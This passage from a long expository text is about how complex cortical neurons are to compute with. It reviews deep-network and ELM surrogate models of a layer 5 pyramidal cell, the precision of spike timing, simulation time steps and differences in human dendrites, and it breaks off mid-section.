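Removing the NMDA receptors is the most informative experiment in the study because it changes the neuron and keeps the rest of the method the same. The cell kept its branching shape, calcium channels and other active currents, but a network with one hidden layer could now imitate it. So a complicated dendritic tree with many kinds of channel does not by itself require a deep network. This model needs one because of its voltage-dependent synapses.

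It is less clear which property of the receptors is responsible. In the simulation, the NMDA current decays with a time constant of 70 milliseconds and the AMPA current with one of 3 milliseconds. Removing the NMDA receptors therefore shortened the time over which each input affected the cell, and eliminated the amplification between neighbouring synapses. It also reduced the total current, so the experimenters had to give this version of the cell more input than the original to keep it firing about once a second. Testing a synapse with an equally slow current that didn't depend on voltage would help separate these effects.

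The one-layer network's short memory may also explain part of its poor score on the full cell. It used only the last 43 milliseconds of input, and an NMDA current still has more than half its peak strength after that time. But the experimenters also varied the time window and compared the best network they had found at each depth, and the cell with NMDA receptors still needed considerably larger networks than the cell without them.

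Other channels also made the cell harder to predict. Removing a potassium channel called SK from the soma of the cell without NMDA receptors improved spike prediction by both small and large networks. SK opens when calcium has built up inside the cell, and it makes further spikes less likely. The cell's response to new input therefore depends on how much it has fired recently, which a network that receives only the synaptic input must infer from that input.

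### What the filters respond to

The first layer receives the synaptic input directly, so its filters show which synapses the network uses and at what delays. In the network for the full cell, one unit responded to input on the basal dendrites and the oblique dendrites (side branches of the apical trunk), but not on the apical tuft. Another responded mainly to the tuft. Its activity rose when the tuft had received excitation without inhibition during the previous 40 milliseconds, and inhibition lowered its activity more than excitation raised it.

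Filters for the tuft generally spanned a longer time than filters for inputs near the soma. Beniaguev and colleagues suggest that the exact timing of tuft input matters less. This fits cable theory, in which fast signals fade more than slow ones on the way to the soma.

Without NMDA receptors, the weights for the tuft were almost zero in every filter, although the cell still produced an occasional calcium spike. The remaining filters looked like ordinary synaptic potentials reversed in time. Scattered input to the tuft therefore seems to need NMDA receptors to have any effect on the cell's output. This offers another partial explanation for the drop in complexity, since a network that doesn't need to model the tuft has less of the neuron to reproduce.

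The four units for the single branch each picked out a different pattern:

- very recent input near the soma
- recent input near the tip
- input that moves from the tip towards the soma
- a long period of input near the tip followed by precisely timed input near the soma

The third pattern is a preference for inward sequences, which Branco's group had found in slices. Many filters in the network for the full cell also preferred one direction. The published version describes a branch as comparing its input with a set of templates, each a pattern in space and time.

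This is a helpful way to think about a branch, but it does not identify parts of the neuron that correspond to the templates. Networks with different filters could predict the spikes equally well. The experimenters' choices also shaped some features of the filters. Accuracy hardly depended on how they divided the total time window among the layers, and they gave the first layer a long window mainly to make the filters easier to see.

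### Inputs unlike the training data

To test whether the small network for the single branch could handle unusual input, Beniaguev and colleagues trained it on random spikes and then gave it the sequences from Branco's experiments. In each sequence, the nine synapses fired once each, 5 milliseconds apart, in a shuffled order. Such regular sequences almost never occur in random input. The network's predictions of the peak voltage had a correlation of 0.99 with the simulated values. A formula that Branco's group had designed for these sequences, based on the direction in which the synapses fired, had a correlation of 0.86.

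According to the published version, the deep network for the full cell also generalised well to inputs far outside its training range. This makes it less likely that the network only learned the cell's average behaviour. But these tests compared the network with the same simulation that supplied its training data. If the voltage dependence of the simulated NMDA receptors is too steep, for example, the network will reproduce the error and still score well.

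### What the number of layers means

The number of layers needed depends on how accurate the network has to be. One layer of 128 units reached 0.9769 on the full cell, which would have been enough for a target of 0.97. The same layer would have missed a target of 0.995 even on the cell without NMDA receptors, for which a four-layer network with 64 channels per layer reached 0.9959. No biological fact establishes 0.99 as the right target, so choosing it requires a judgement about how much error in a neuron's spike timing the rest of the brain can tolerate.

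In principle, a single layer with enough units could also imitate the neuron, though it might need exponentially more units and much more data and training time. Michael London told Quanta Magazine that the relationship between the number of layers and complexity isn't obvious. Needing five layers instead of four doesn't make a neuron more complex by a fixed amount, and needing a network of 1,000 units doesn't mean the neuron is 1,000 times as complex as an artificial one.

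The neuron also could not learn everything that a seven-layer network can. Training adjusted the weights in all the layers. According to the preprint's interpretation, learning in a real neuron would change only the first layer, which contains the synapses, while the later layers represent fixed properties of the cell. Beniaguev and colleagues nevertheless conclude that networks of cortical neurons are deeper, and potentially more powerful, than their wiring suggests. The added power is only potential because a function can be hard to imitate without being useful. ELSC leaves the question of which of these capabilities the brain uses to future work.

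As Quanta Magazine notes, real neurons could be more complex than the simulated cell, which leaves out much of their biology. For example, it lacks local sodium spikes that match recordings. But if real NMDA receptors respond less steeply to voltage or are less common on the dendrites than the simulated ones, a smaller network might be enough to reproduce the real cell.

The size of the network is only an upper bound on the size needed to reproduce the simulated neuron. Training may miss a smaller network that would do equally well, and the group searched only two families, fully connected networks and TCNs. London said they had tried many architectures and mostly failed. The group released its simulated data so that others could look for simpler networks, and Spieler and colleagues later reached the same accuracy with fewer than 10,000 weights.

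## Smaller models of the same neuron

Spieler and colleagues suspected that the convolutional network needed millions of weights because its structure was poorly suited to the task, not because the neuron was that complicated. They trained a different kind of model, the Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron, on the same simulated data. The ELM keeps a small set of numbers that summarise its past input. Every millisecond it updates these numbers and predicts the simulated neuron's spikes and voltage from them alone.

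### Inside the ELM neuron

For each millisecond t, Spieler and colleagues compute four quantities in turn:

s(t) = κₛ · s(t−1) + wₛ · x(t)

Δm(t) = tanh(N[s(t), κₘ · m(t−1)])

m(t) = κₘ · m(t−1) + λ · (1 − κₘ) · Δm(t)

y(t) = wₒ · m(t)

The first line computes the synaptic traces. The vector x(t) holds the 1,278 inputs, with 1 for a spike at an excitatory synapse, −1 for a spike at an inhibitory synapse and 0 for no spike. Each input has its own trace s, which jumps by the synaptic weight wₛ when a spike arrives and then fades. The fraction of the trace that remains after each time step is κₛ = e^(−Δt/τₛ), where Δt is the length of the step and τₛ is the time constant of the trace. With a step of 1 millisecond and a time constant of 5 milliseconds, κₛ is 82%.

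In the second line, N is a small neural network with one hidden layer. It takes all the traces and the current memory m as inputs and outputs a proposed change to each memory unit, which the tanh function keeps between −1 and 1. Because the memory is an input, the same synaptic spikes can have different effects depending on what happened shortly before, just as they affect a dendrite differently when it is already depolarised.

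The third line updates the memory. At each step, a unit keeps a fraction κₘ = e^(−Δt/τₘ) of its value, where τₘ is the unit's own time constant, which training adjusts. A unit with a time constant of 25 milliseconds keeps 96% of its value at each one-millisecond step. The constant λ, set to 10, lets the memory change quickly, so a proposal of 1 adds 0.39 to that unit in one step.

The last line is a linear readout. Two weighted sums of the memory units, with weights wₒ, give the spike prediction and the voltage at the soma.

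The version that matched the convolutional network has 20 memory units and 40 hidden units in N. Connecting 1,278 inputs to 40 hidden units takes 51,120 weights, which is nearly all of the model's 53,000 parameters. The Branch-ELM variant avoids most of this cost by adding up neighbouring traces first:

bⱼ(t) = sum of the traces on branch j

N then takes 45 branch totals instead of 1,278 separate traces, so it needs only 1,800 weights to connect its inputs to the hidden units. But the model has to learn 4,500 synaptic weights wₛ, 100 for each branch, because N can no longer adjust each input separately.

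Each branch in the model is a window of consecutive inputs in the data set rather than an anatomical branch. Neighbouring inputs in the data set usually sit close together on the same dendrite. The windows overlap, so each input contributes to three or four of them on average. This loosely resembles the sliding windows that Polsky and colleagues proposed for real dendrites. The grouping matters, because accuracy fell when the experimenters ignored the order of the inputs.

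### The same accuracy with fewer parameters

The target was an AUC of 0.991, which the seven-layer network had reached. For comparison, Spieler and colleagues trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a widely used general-purpose model that carries information from one time step to the next.

| Model | Parameters | Spike AUC | Typical voltage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1,280 | 0.9117 | 2.29 mV |
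| ELM with one memory unit and no hidden layer | 1,286 | 0.9255 | 1.60 mV |
| Branch-ELM, 15 memory units | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 0.66 mV |
| Branch-ELM, 20 memory units | 8,104 | 0.9924 | 0.64 mV |
| ELM, 20 memory units | About 53,000 | 0.9918 | 0.64 mV |
| LSTM | About 266,000 | 0.9913 | 0.64 mV |
| Convolutional network | About 10 million | 0.9911 | 0.71 mV |

Most of the reduction in parameters comes from giving the model a memory. Replacing the convolutional network with an LSTM, which has no features borrowed from neurons, cuts the number of parameters about 38-fold. The ELM design cuts it another fivefold, and summing inputs by branch cuts it a further 6.5-fold. That last step reduces the amount of arithmetic less, to about a third.

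Making the models larger barely improves their predictions. The AUC levels off at about 0.9925 for an LSTM with 1.5 million parameters, and at 0.9927 for both an ELM with 297,000 and a Branch-ELM with 11,100. Spieler and colleagues suspect that the remaining error comes from uncertainty in the data set. The 1-millisecond time step may contribute, because it hides the exact arrival time of each input.

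### Why a memory saves so many weights

Suppose the effect of an input fades with a time constant of 25 milliseconds. A recurrent model, which feeds its own state into its next step, can represent this with one stored number that it multiplies by 0.96 every millisecond. A convolutional filter stores nothing between steps, so it needs a separate weight for each millisecond of delay, or 75 weights to follow the effect until only 5% remains. For 1,278 inputs, a single filter needs about 96,000 weights, while the recurrent model needs 1,278 weights and one time constant.

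The difference grows when the response depends on the neuron's current state. Whether new input triggers a calcium spike depends on how depolarised the apical dendrite already is. That depends on earlier inputs, whose effects depended on the inputs before them. The ELM neuron stores the result of this history in its memory units, while the convolutional network has to reconstruct it every millisecond from a window of past spikes. Extra layers let the convolutional network follow a longer chain of dependence.

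Some of the seven layers may therefore represent the passage of time rather than stages in the dendritic tree. The ELM neuron is also deeper than its single hidden layer suggests. That layer acts every millisecond on the result from the previous millisecond, so the effect of an input can pass through it 100 times in 100 milliseconds. But it uses the same weights each time, whereas each layer of the convolutional network has its own.

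### How much memory and nonlinearity the fit requires

Spieler and colleagues varied the parts of the model one at a time to find out which mattered. The ELM neuron needed 10 to 20 memory units, while an integrate-and-fire neuron has only one state variable, its voltage. With 10 units the AUC was 0.9878, and with 20 it was 0.9918.

The method does not impose this requirement, since an ELM with one memory unit and no hidden layer accurately fitted data generated from an integrate-and-fire neuron. The experimenters also tried fitting the layer 5 data with an adaptive integrate-and-fire model, which has a second variable that makes it harder for the cell to fire after each spike. It did no better than the ordinary version. This is weak evidence about the value of a second variable, because the fitted models may never have reached their spiking threshold, and without spikes the adaptation has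 no effect.

The model was also less accurate when its memory time constants could not reach at least 25 milliseconds. A range of time constants worked best, but giving every unit the same constant of about 25 milliseconds was good enough. This value is typical of a cortical neuron's membrane time constant, but it isn't a measurement of one process in the simulated cell. The memory units affect one another through N, so their combined activity can outlast any single time constant, which may help the model follow the slower NMDA current.

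Removing the hidden layer from N, or making it much smaller, reduced accuracy considerably, so the inputs have to interact nonlinearly. Branch-ELM loses no accuracy even though it first adds the inputs within each window linearly, so the nonlinear interaction can come after this sum. Spieler and colleagues take this as support for nearly linear computation within a branch.

This can be consistent with the slice experiments, in which neighbouring inputs reinforced each other strongly, because N can apply a threshold to each branch total, much as the two-layer model does, and so amplify the inputs after summing them. The fit did not require the effects of location within a branch that Jadi and Mel's augmented model includes. Random input rarely contains the tight clusters that would reveal such effects, so this result may not hold for every pattern of input.

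The ELM neuron's memory units don't correspond to particular channels or compartments, so Spieler and colleagues do not present it as an account of the cell's mechanisms. They also used it as a unit for machine-learning tasks. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (Spieler, Martius and Levina, 2026) builds networks from a modified version.

### Surrogates built for speed

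Other groups have trained surrogate models mainly to make large simulations faster. Oláh, Pedersen and colleagues (2022), in *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*, combined convolutional layers with an LSTM in a network of about 2 million parameters. They trained it on the layer 5 cell of Hay and colleagues, with synapses at 200 sites, and gave it the previous 64 milliseconds of voltage as well as the synaptic input.

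When the network predicted one step ahead from the true voltage, its predictions had a correlation of 0.999 with the simulation. Simulating a network of neurons is harder because the surrogate has to continue from its own predictions, so its errors can build up. When tested this way, it found 67% of the cell's spikes, and 68% of the spikes it produced were real. These percentages can't be compared directly with an AUC, which doesn't depend on a cutoff for what counts as a spike.

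Oláh and colleagues estimate, partly by extrapolation, that the speedup for 5,000 such cells is four to five orders of magnitude. This estimate depends heavily on the speed of the original simulation. In their tests, NEURON, the standard program for biophysical models, took 186 seconds to simulate 100 milliseconds of one cell. *Multitask learning of a biophysically-detailed neuron model* (Verhellen, Beshkov and colleagues, 2024) reports 1 second for the same cell and duration. Differences in hardware and settings may explain the gap, but if the original simulation takes 1 second, the speedup would be about 420-fold for 5,000 cells and there would be none for one cell.

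Verhellen and colleagues trained their networks on a larger task, predicting the voltage in all 639 compartments of the cell. These predictions would help researchers calculate the electric fields that neurons produce around them, which electrodes in or on the brain can record. The most accurate network had 12 million parameters. Its typical error was 3.78 mV, while the voltages had a standard deviation of 13.2 mV, so it explained roughly 92% of the variance. Its separate output for spikes at the soma failed, although spikes were visible in the predicted voltage.

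The reported speedup of two orders of magnitude was for a simpler network with a typical error of 4.81 mV. When simulating 1,000 neurons, that network was about 93 times faster than NEURON, but the most accurate network was less than three times faster. Part of the speedup in both comparisons comes from the hardware, because the networks ran on a graphics processor and NEURON ran on a single CPU core.

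A hybrid approach keeps some of the biophysics. In *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs*, Beck, Deistler and colleagues (2026) reduced a 154-compartment model of a CA1 pyramidal neuron to a soma with its usual channels and a learned substitute for the dendrites:

C · dV/dt = I + f(V, z)

dz/dt = g(V, z)

C is the membrane capacitance, and I is the sum of the injected current and the known channel currents at the soma. A small neural network, f, gives the current from the dendrites. Another, g, gives the rate of change of z, a short list of hidden variables that summarises the state of the dendrites. Differential equations that contain neural networks in this way are called neural ordinary differential equations, or neural ODEs.

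Two hidden variables were enough to keep the typical error to about 4.8 mV over a trace that included spikes, and one gave almost the same result. With 32 units per layer in its neural networks, the hybrid ran up to 9.5 times faster than the full model, but with 256 or more, most of that speed advantage disappeared. Beck and colleagues used 512 units for the close fit shown as their main example, so that fit came from a version with little speed advantage.

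One or two variables are far fewer than the ELM neuron's 10 to 20, but the task was also much easier. The only input was a steady current into the soma, so the dendrites only responded to the soma's activity. Input from thousands of synapses on separate branches can put the dendrites into many more states.

The same limitation applies to *NOBLE*, in which Ghafourpour, Duruisseaux and colleagues (2025) trained one network to imitate 50 versions of a biophysical model of a single human inhibitory neuron. The network predicts the voltage at the soma during a step of injected current and runs 4,200 times faster than the numerical solver. In *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale*, Ghafourpour, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the method to three inhibitory cell types, with one network for each. The errors were 1.7 to 2.7% for voltage and 12 to 19% for the number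 of spikes, and the computational saving was up to 3,640-fold. For one cell type, the spike-count error rose to 53% on cells left out of the training. A related model, *Conditional Flow Matching for Single-Neuron Electrophysiology* (2026), predicts a range of possible voltage responses to each current instead of a single one.

The extended study also compared the biophysical models with recordings from the human neurons they represent. The number of spikes differed by 35 to 50%, much more than the surrogates differed from the biophysical models. This comparison is rough because it used only one or two recordings per cell, but it suggests that for these cells, the biophysical models are a larger source of error than the surrogates.

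### What a parameter count depends on

Oláh and colleagues also tested their networks on a spiking point neuron, which has no dendrites. A ten-layer network with 2.5 million parameters explained only 4% of the variance in the neuron's voltage, while the combined convolutional and LSTM network explained 79% with slightly fewer parameters. Since millions of parameters can fail to reproduce a point neuron and 5,329 can reproduce a layer 5 cell, the parameter count depends at least as much on the fitting network as on the neuron.

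The smallest successful Branch-ELM has 5,329 parameters, of which 2,925 are synaptic weights. Even a point neuron needs one such weight per input. The other 2,400 or so parameters describe everything else, including the dendrites, the channels and spike generation. A better-chosen design might need fewer.

Accuracy dropped when Spieler and colleagues removed either the multiple state variables or the nonlinear integration, so the need for both is better supported than the exact number of variables. A model with different building blocks could store the same information in fewer variables. The number needed also depends on the target, which required the models to place each spike in the correct millisecond.

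## How precisely a neuron's timing must be modelled

Simulating one second of a neuron's activity takes 1,000 steps if the model updates every millisecond and 10,000 if it updates every 0.1 milliseconds. If each step needs the same arithmetic, the finer model needs ten times as much computation. Carlsmith gives figures for two models that represent the cell as one compartment. An integrate-and-fire neuron takes 5 to 13 FLOP per millisecond, or 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which uses differential equations to describe the currents behind a spike, takes about 120 FLOP per 0.1 milliseconds, or 1.2 million FLOP/s. That is about 90 to 240 times as much, and the shorter step accounts for a factor of ten.

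The right time step depends on how precisely the neuron can time its spikes, how precisely other cells use that timing, and how small a step the numerical method needs to stay accurate. These can differ widely. For example, a neuron might time its spikes more precisely than any other cell requires, and a simulation might need very short steps only to keep the numerical method stable.

### How precisely a neuron can fire

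In *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, Mainen and Sejnowski (1995) repeatedly injected the same current into the soma of a neuron in slices of rat cortex. They blocked the main synaptic receptors, so nearly all the variation between trials came from the cell itself.

When a constant current was applied repeatedly for 0.9 seconds, the first spike came at almost the same moment in each trial, with a standard deviation of 0.6 milliseconds. By the last spike, the standard deviation had grown to 31 milliseconds, although the number of spikes hardly changed between trials. A random error in one interval between spikes shifts every later spike. If the errors are independent, the accumulated error grows with the square root of the number of intervals, so an error of 9 milliseconds per interval becomes 31 milliseconds after 12 intervals.

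The experimenters then added random fluctuations that resembled the combined effect of many synapses. Now the spikes lined up throughout the trial. In the most repeatable recordings from each of ten cells, nearly all the spikes fell into clusters with a standard deviation below 1 millisecond. A simple approximation helps explain the difference:

timing error ≈ voltage noise / speed at which the voltage rises

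If the voltage noise is 0.2 mV, the spike time varies by about 1 millisecond when the voltage approaches threshold at 0.2 mV per millisecond, but by only about 0.1 millisecond when it approaches at 2 mV per millisecond. Each sharp rise in current also gives the cell a new reference point, so earlier timing errors matter less. When experimenters smoothed the fluctuations in the current, spike timing became less precise, and when they made the fluctuations smaller, the spike patterns became less repeatable. A neuron's timing precision therefore depends on its input and has no single value.

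This experiment bypassed the synapses and dendrites, which could add noise. *Philosophy of the Spike* (Brette, 2015) cites later slice experiments in which researchers used light to stimulate the cells that send input to a cortical neuron. The neuron still responded reliably, possibly because cells often connect through several synapses. Firing is much more variable in living animals, but Holt, Softky and colleagues (1996) presented evidence that the spiking mechanism isn't noisy there either. Most of the variability probably comes from the input.

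### Where the brain uses precise timing

The clearest examples of precise timing come from the senses. The auditory neurons that help birds locate sounds respond to differences of 10 to 100 microseconds. Carlsmith also cites work on the salamander's visual system, which uses precise spike timing to encode visual patterns quickly.

Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) found similar evidence for touch in the cortex. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, they recorded from the barrel cortex of mice that were moving their whiskers. More than 70% of the spikes came in millisecond-scale periods after a whisker touched something. The number of spikes per touch often varied as little as is mathematically possible. For example, a neuron that averages half a spike per touch has to fire on some touches and not on others, so the variance can't be lower than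 0.25. If spikes occurred at random at the same average rate, the variance would be 0.5.

These cells are close to the sensory input, and other tasks may use slower signals. The review *Contribution of spike timing to the neural code* associates encoding sensory information with timescales of milliseconds to tens of milliseconds, and accumulating evidence and stabilising decisions with timescales of hundreds of milliseconds to seconds.

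There is also some evidence from humans. Xie and colleagues recorded from single neurons while people sorted what they saw into categories. *A proposal for realizing cognitive functions using traveling waves* reports that the order of spikes within bursts carried information that firing rates and response delays did not. Combining the two kinds of information identified the categories better than either alone. This shows that researchers can extract the information, but it doesn't show that other neurons use it.

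The speed of recognition is another argument that spike timing matters. Simon Thorpe and colleagues have argued that people and animals recognise things too quickly for the brain to measure firing rates over tens to hundreds of milliseconds. A neuron that fires five times a second produces, on average, one spike every 200 milliseconds, too few to convey a rate quickly. However, 1,000 similar neurons would together produce about 100 spikes in 20 milliseconds, so a fast response could still depend on the average rate of a large group.

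### The case for coarse timing

In most of the cortex, the number and timing of spikes vary when a stimulus is repeated. Michael Shadlen and William Newsome argued in the 1990s that cortical neurons sum their inputs too imprecisely to preserve fine timing. In their model, the membrane potential wanders randomly towards threshold, so only firing rates carry information, and estimating a rate reliably requires many neurons. The review *Neural synchrony in cortical networks* objects that the model predicts small, steady voltage fluctuations, whereas recordings from living animals show quiet periods interrupted by large, brief jumps. These jumps suggest that many inputs arrive together.

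Another argument comes from London and colleagues (2010), who added single spikes in rat cortex and measured how the disturbance spread. *The Effect of Single Pyramidal Neuron Firing* lists the study among those in which one cell's firing raised the firing rate of its targets. If each extra spike causes more than one further spike, the disturbance grows until the exact pattern of firing has changed across the network. Synapses constantly fail at random, which would keep disrupting any exact pattern the brain depended on.

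When Izhikevich and Edelman (2007) changed one spike out of millions in a simulated network, all the firing reorganised within half a second. Carlsmith considers such results plausible evidence against needing to model timing very precisely, and guesses that firing rates are enough in many contexts, but not all. Some brain implants work with coarse timing, counting neural signals in windows of 20 or 100 milliseconds. These counts therefore contain useful information, though a neuron may not process its inputs the way an implant does.

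A newer experiment suggests that a disturbance can spread widely without becoming noise. In *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex*, Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2025) used light to make single layer 2/3 neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice fire extra spikes. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15% of the other neurons they recorded fired more, and fewer than 1% fired less. A computer given only the other neurons' activity could identify the stimulated cell, from up to ten candidates, about 60% of the time. The information faded soon after the stimulation ended. The experiment couldn't test whether the exact millisecond of a spike mattered, because it usually added several spikes rather than one and the camera took a frame only every 22 milliseconds.

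### Why variability does not rule out precise timing

Brette objects to the argument from variability because a response can differ between trials without being random. A neuron is never in exactly the same state twice, because attention, memory and the surrounding activity change. In the visual cortex, the activity of neighbouring neurons predicts much of the variation in a cell's response, so the predicted part can't be noise private to the cell.

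A chaotic network can still contain regular patterns, so it differs from a random one. The weather is unpredictable weeks ahead, but a rapid fall in air pressure is often followed by rain. Likewise, a short sequence of spikes could have the same effect each time it recurs, even if no one could predict when it would recur. Precise coordination can also make individual neurons look unreliable. If a circuit needs one spike at a particular moment and either of two neurons can supply it, each neuron may fire on only some trials even though the circuit gets its spike on every trial.

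Most timing theories depend on when neurons fire relative to one another, not relative to the stimulus. Suppose two neurons each fire once per trial, at the same random moment in a 100-millisecond window, and a third neuron fires if their spikes arrive within 5 milliseconds of each other. The third neuron fires on every trial. If one neuron's spikes were instead paired with the other's spikes from different trials, both firing rates would be unchanged, but the third neuron would fire only about 10% of the time. A model that used only the average rates would predict the same output in both cases.

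A simulation of rat cortex supports part of Brette's case. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) found that random transmitter release made the network's activity diverge rapidly, but that weak input from the thalamus could temporarily overcome this chaos and produce reliable spike times.

Brette's argument shows that variable spiking doesn't imply that neurons compute with firing rates, but it doesn't establish that the cortex relies on millisecond timing. Theories based on coincident inputs need relative spike timing to be stable only over a neuron's integration window, which Brette estimates is at most a few tens of milliseconds. Even a brain that computes with individual spikes might therefore tolerate timing errors of several milliseconds.

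### How the target changes the apparent complexity

Suppose a model predicts the correct number of spikes, but its spike times have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds. Its score depends heavily on the width of the time bins:

| Width of each time bin | Spikes placed in the correct bin |
|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 8% |
| 10 milliseconds | 61% |
| 20 milliseconds | 80% |
| 100 milliseconds | 96% |

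The same model would fail a test with a 1-millisecond target, such as the one set for the deep networks, and pass a test of firing rates over 100 milliseconds. Comparing the earlier two-layer and seven-layer models doesn't isolate the effect of the timing target, because their cells and inputs differed too. Researchers would have to fit networks to one simulated neuron with targets of, say, 1, 10 and 100 milliseconds and compare the smallest networks that succeeded.

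But precise timing doesn't always require a complicated model. Carlsmith cites a 2005 study by Brette and Wulfram Gerstner in which an extended integrate-and-fire model predicted 96% of a more detailed model's spikes to within 2 milliseconds. The researchers injected the input directly, so the simple model didn't have to account for thousands of synapses on a dendritic tree. The layer 5 task is probably hard because it combines millisecond targets with dendritic input.

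One possible target for a model is to match a real neuron as closely as the neuron repeats its own response to the same input. In 2014, Richard Naud and colleagues tested a two-compartment model on layer 5 neurons in slices, with fluctuating current entering both the soma and the apical dendrite. The model's spikes matched the real ones 50% of the time, or 72% after the researchers allowed for the cells' own variability. The real cells therefore matched their own responses only about 70% of the time by the same measure. To match them more closely than that, a model would have to predict noise. This standard is harder to apply in a living animal, because some of the variation may come from inputs that no one recorded.

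A model that doesn't have to predict the exact time of each output spike may still need precise input times. In the example with two synchronised neurons, the third neuron's average firing rate depends on whether its inputs arrive within 5 milliseconds of each other.

### How small the simulation steps must be

The simplest numerical method assumes that a variable keeps changing at its current speed throughout a step. For a voltage V, measured from rest and decaying with time constant τ, one step of length Δt gives

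V(t + Δt) = (1 − Δt/τ) · V(t)

If τ is 20 milliseconds, a true exponential decay leaves 36.8% of the voltage after 20 milliseconds. Steps of 1 millisecond give 35.8%, and steps of 0.1 milliseconds give 36.7%. Both errors are small, and shortening the step tenfold reduces the error about tenfold.

Fast ion channels cause a more serious problem. If a channel variable has a time constant of 0.2 milliseconds, a step of 1 millisecond multiplies its distance from equilibrium by −4, so the variable swings back and forth by growing amounts instead of settling. With a step of 0.1 milliseconds, the factor is 0.5 and the variable settles. The simulation needs short steps because the channel is fast, whether or not any other neuron is sensitive to a difference of 0.1 milliseconds.

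Other methods avoid some of this computation. Multiplying by e^(−Δt/τ) instead of 1 − Δt/τ gives the exact decay for any step length, and the ELM neuron updates its synaptic traces this way. Surrogate models can leave out the fast channel variables and learn only their effect on the spikes, so they can work in 1-millisecond steps even if the original equations need shorter ones. For an integrate-and-fire neuron receiving a constant current, a formula gives the exact time of the next spike without intermediate steps.

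### A theoretical limit on accurate simulation

Fono, Wedlich and colleagues (2026), in *Complexity Theory meets Ordinary Differential Equations*, proved that simulating even a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron can take a very long time if the answer has to be accurate enough. For some inputs, the time needed to calculate the input current to n correct binary digits grows only as a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³, but the time needed to calculate the neuron's response to n digits grows faster than any polynomial. They call this complexity blowup.

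The basic idea is visible in a simpler equation, where V is again measured from rest, a is the leak rate and u(t) is the input:

dV/dt = −a · V + u(t)

V(t) = e^(−at) · V(0) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−a(t−s)) · u(s) ds

If the input is u(s) = e^(−as) · f(s), the exponentials combine and the solution becomes

V(t) = e^(−at) · [V(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(s) ds]

Finding the voltage now requires integrating f. Harvey Friedman showed in 1984 that some smooth functions are easy to calculate at any point but have integrals as hard to compute as any problem in #P, a class of problems that involve counting solutions. Fono and colleagues extended the argument to a neuron with separate equations for voltage and synaptic current. The result assumes that some problems in #P have no fast solution method, as computer scientists generally believe.

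The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that brain simulations need more FLOP/s than existing estimates allow. The proof shows that some input causes the blowup, but it doesn't identify one that a neuron might receive. The blowup might begin only after the voltage has crossed threshold, too late to affect the time of the next spike. It might also not occur for the spike trains that neuron models usually receive.

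The number of digits required matters most. Carlsmith cites Christof Koch's estimate that a neuron's membrane potential has a resolution of 6 to 7 bits, or about 100 distinguishable levels. The theorem describes what happens as the required number of digits grows without limit, so the extra computation could be negligible at 6 to 7 bits. The same growth in computation occurs when simulating a simple circuit with one resistor and one capacitor, so it isn't evidence that neurons are unusually hard to simulate.

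## How human cortical neurons differ

Most of what researchers know about dendrites comes from rats and mice. Living human cortex is available mainly when surgeons treating epilepsy or a brain tumour have to remove healthy-looking tissue to reach the diseased part. Researchers can slice this tissue and record from it much as they do with rodent tissue.

Such samples have drawbacks. Many come from the temporal lobe of adults who have had seizures and taken drugs for them, while the animals used for comparison are healthy. Earlier work found no correlation between patients' disease history and the shape of their neurons, but that doesn't rule out effects of disease on ion channels or synapses. A study may also record dozens of cells from only a handful of people, and cells from the same person are not independent.

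### Larger trees

The dendrites of a human layer 2/3 pyramidal neuron total 11.6 millimetres in length on average, compared with 5.5 millimetres in rodents, according to the review *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*. Individual cells vary widely, and a separate comparison of 30 human and 30 rat neurons gave 9.1 and 5.2 millimetres.

Longer dendrites have room for more synapses. *Unique membrane properties and enhanced signal processing in human neocortical neurons* (Eyal, Verhoog and colleagues, 2016) cites estimates of 15,000 to 30,000 synapses on a human layer 2/3 neuron, about two to four times the 8,000 excitatory synapses on its mouse counterpart, so even a point-neuron model would need more weights to represent the human cell.

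The extra dendrite also changes how the soma responds. *Of mice and men* found that human pyramidal cells have denser branching around the soma than mouse cells, and these branches draw a lot of current. In an example from *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, Rall's ratio of dendritic to somatic conductance was about 40 for a human cell and 20 for a mouse cell. As Rall found for motoneurons, a larger ratio makes the voltage at the soma settle faster. In simulations, it also makes the start of each spike steeper, which helps the cell follow rapid changes in its input. Human layer 2/3 neurons can follow fluctuations of up to about 400 to 600 cycles a second, compared with 100 to 200 in rats.

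### A dispute over the membrane

Capacitance determines how much charge it takes to change the voltage across a patch of membrane. The usual value for neurons is about 1 microfarad per square centimetre, but Eyal's group reported about half that in human layer 2/3 neurons. They fitted biophysical models to the responses of six cells, and measured five others directly by pulling the membrane of the soma away with the nucleus inside. The 11 human cells, from five patients, averaged 0.49, compared with 0.93 for 11 mouse cells.

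A lower capacitance would partly make up for the larger dendritic tree, because each synapse would produce a larger and faster response at the soma. In a model of one of the human cells, about 100 scattered synapses activated together had a 50% chance of triggering a spike. With a capacitance of 0.9, the same chance required about 170 synapses.

Later measurements have mostly failed to confirm the difference. Beaulieu-Laroche, Toloza and colleagues (2018), in *Enhanced Dendritic Compartmentalization in Human Cortical Neurons*, found a capacitance of about 0.9 in layer 5 neurons from both humans and rats, though layer 2/3 neurons could still have been unusual. *Accelerated signal propagation speed in human neocortical dendrites*, whose authors include Idan Segev, the senior author of the 2016 study, then reported direct measurements of layer 2/3 neurons. Capacitance averaged 0.99 in 19 human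 cells and 1.09 in 20 rat cells, a difference that was not statistically significant and was much smaller than a factor of two. It is unclear why the earlier cells were different, but the evidence no longer supports treating low capacitance as a general property of human neurons.

In the same experiments, synaptic-like potentials travelled towards the soma 26% faster in human dendrites than in rat dendrites. In simulations, most of this difference came from the current drawn by the large basal tree, so faster signals do not require an unusual membrane.

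### Layer 5 dendrites with less influence on the soma

Beaulieu-Laroche's group recorded directly from the apical dendrites of human layer 5 neurons, up to 1.8 millimetres from the soma. Their main dendritic dataset had 42 recordings from seven patients and 88 from 22 rats.
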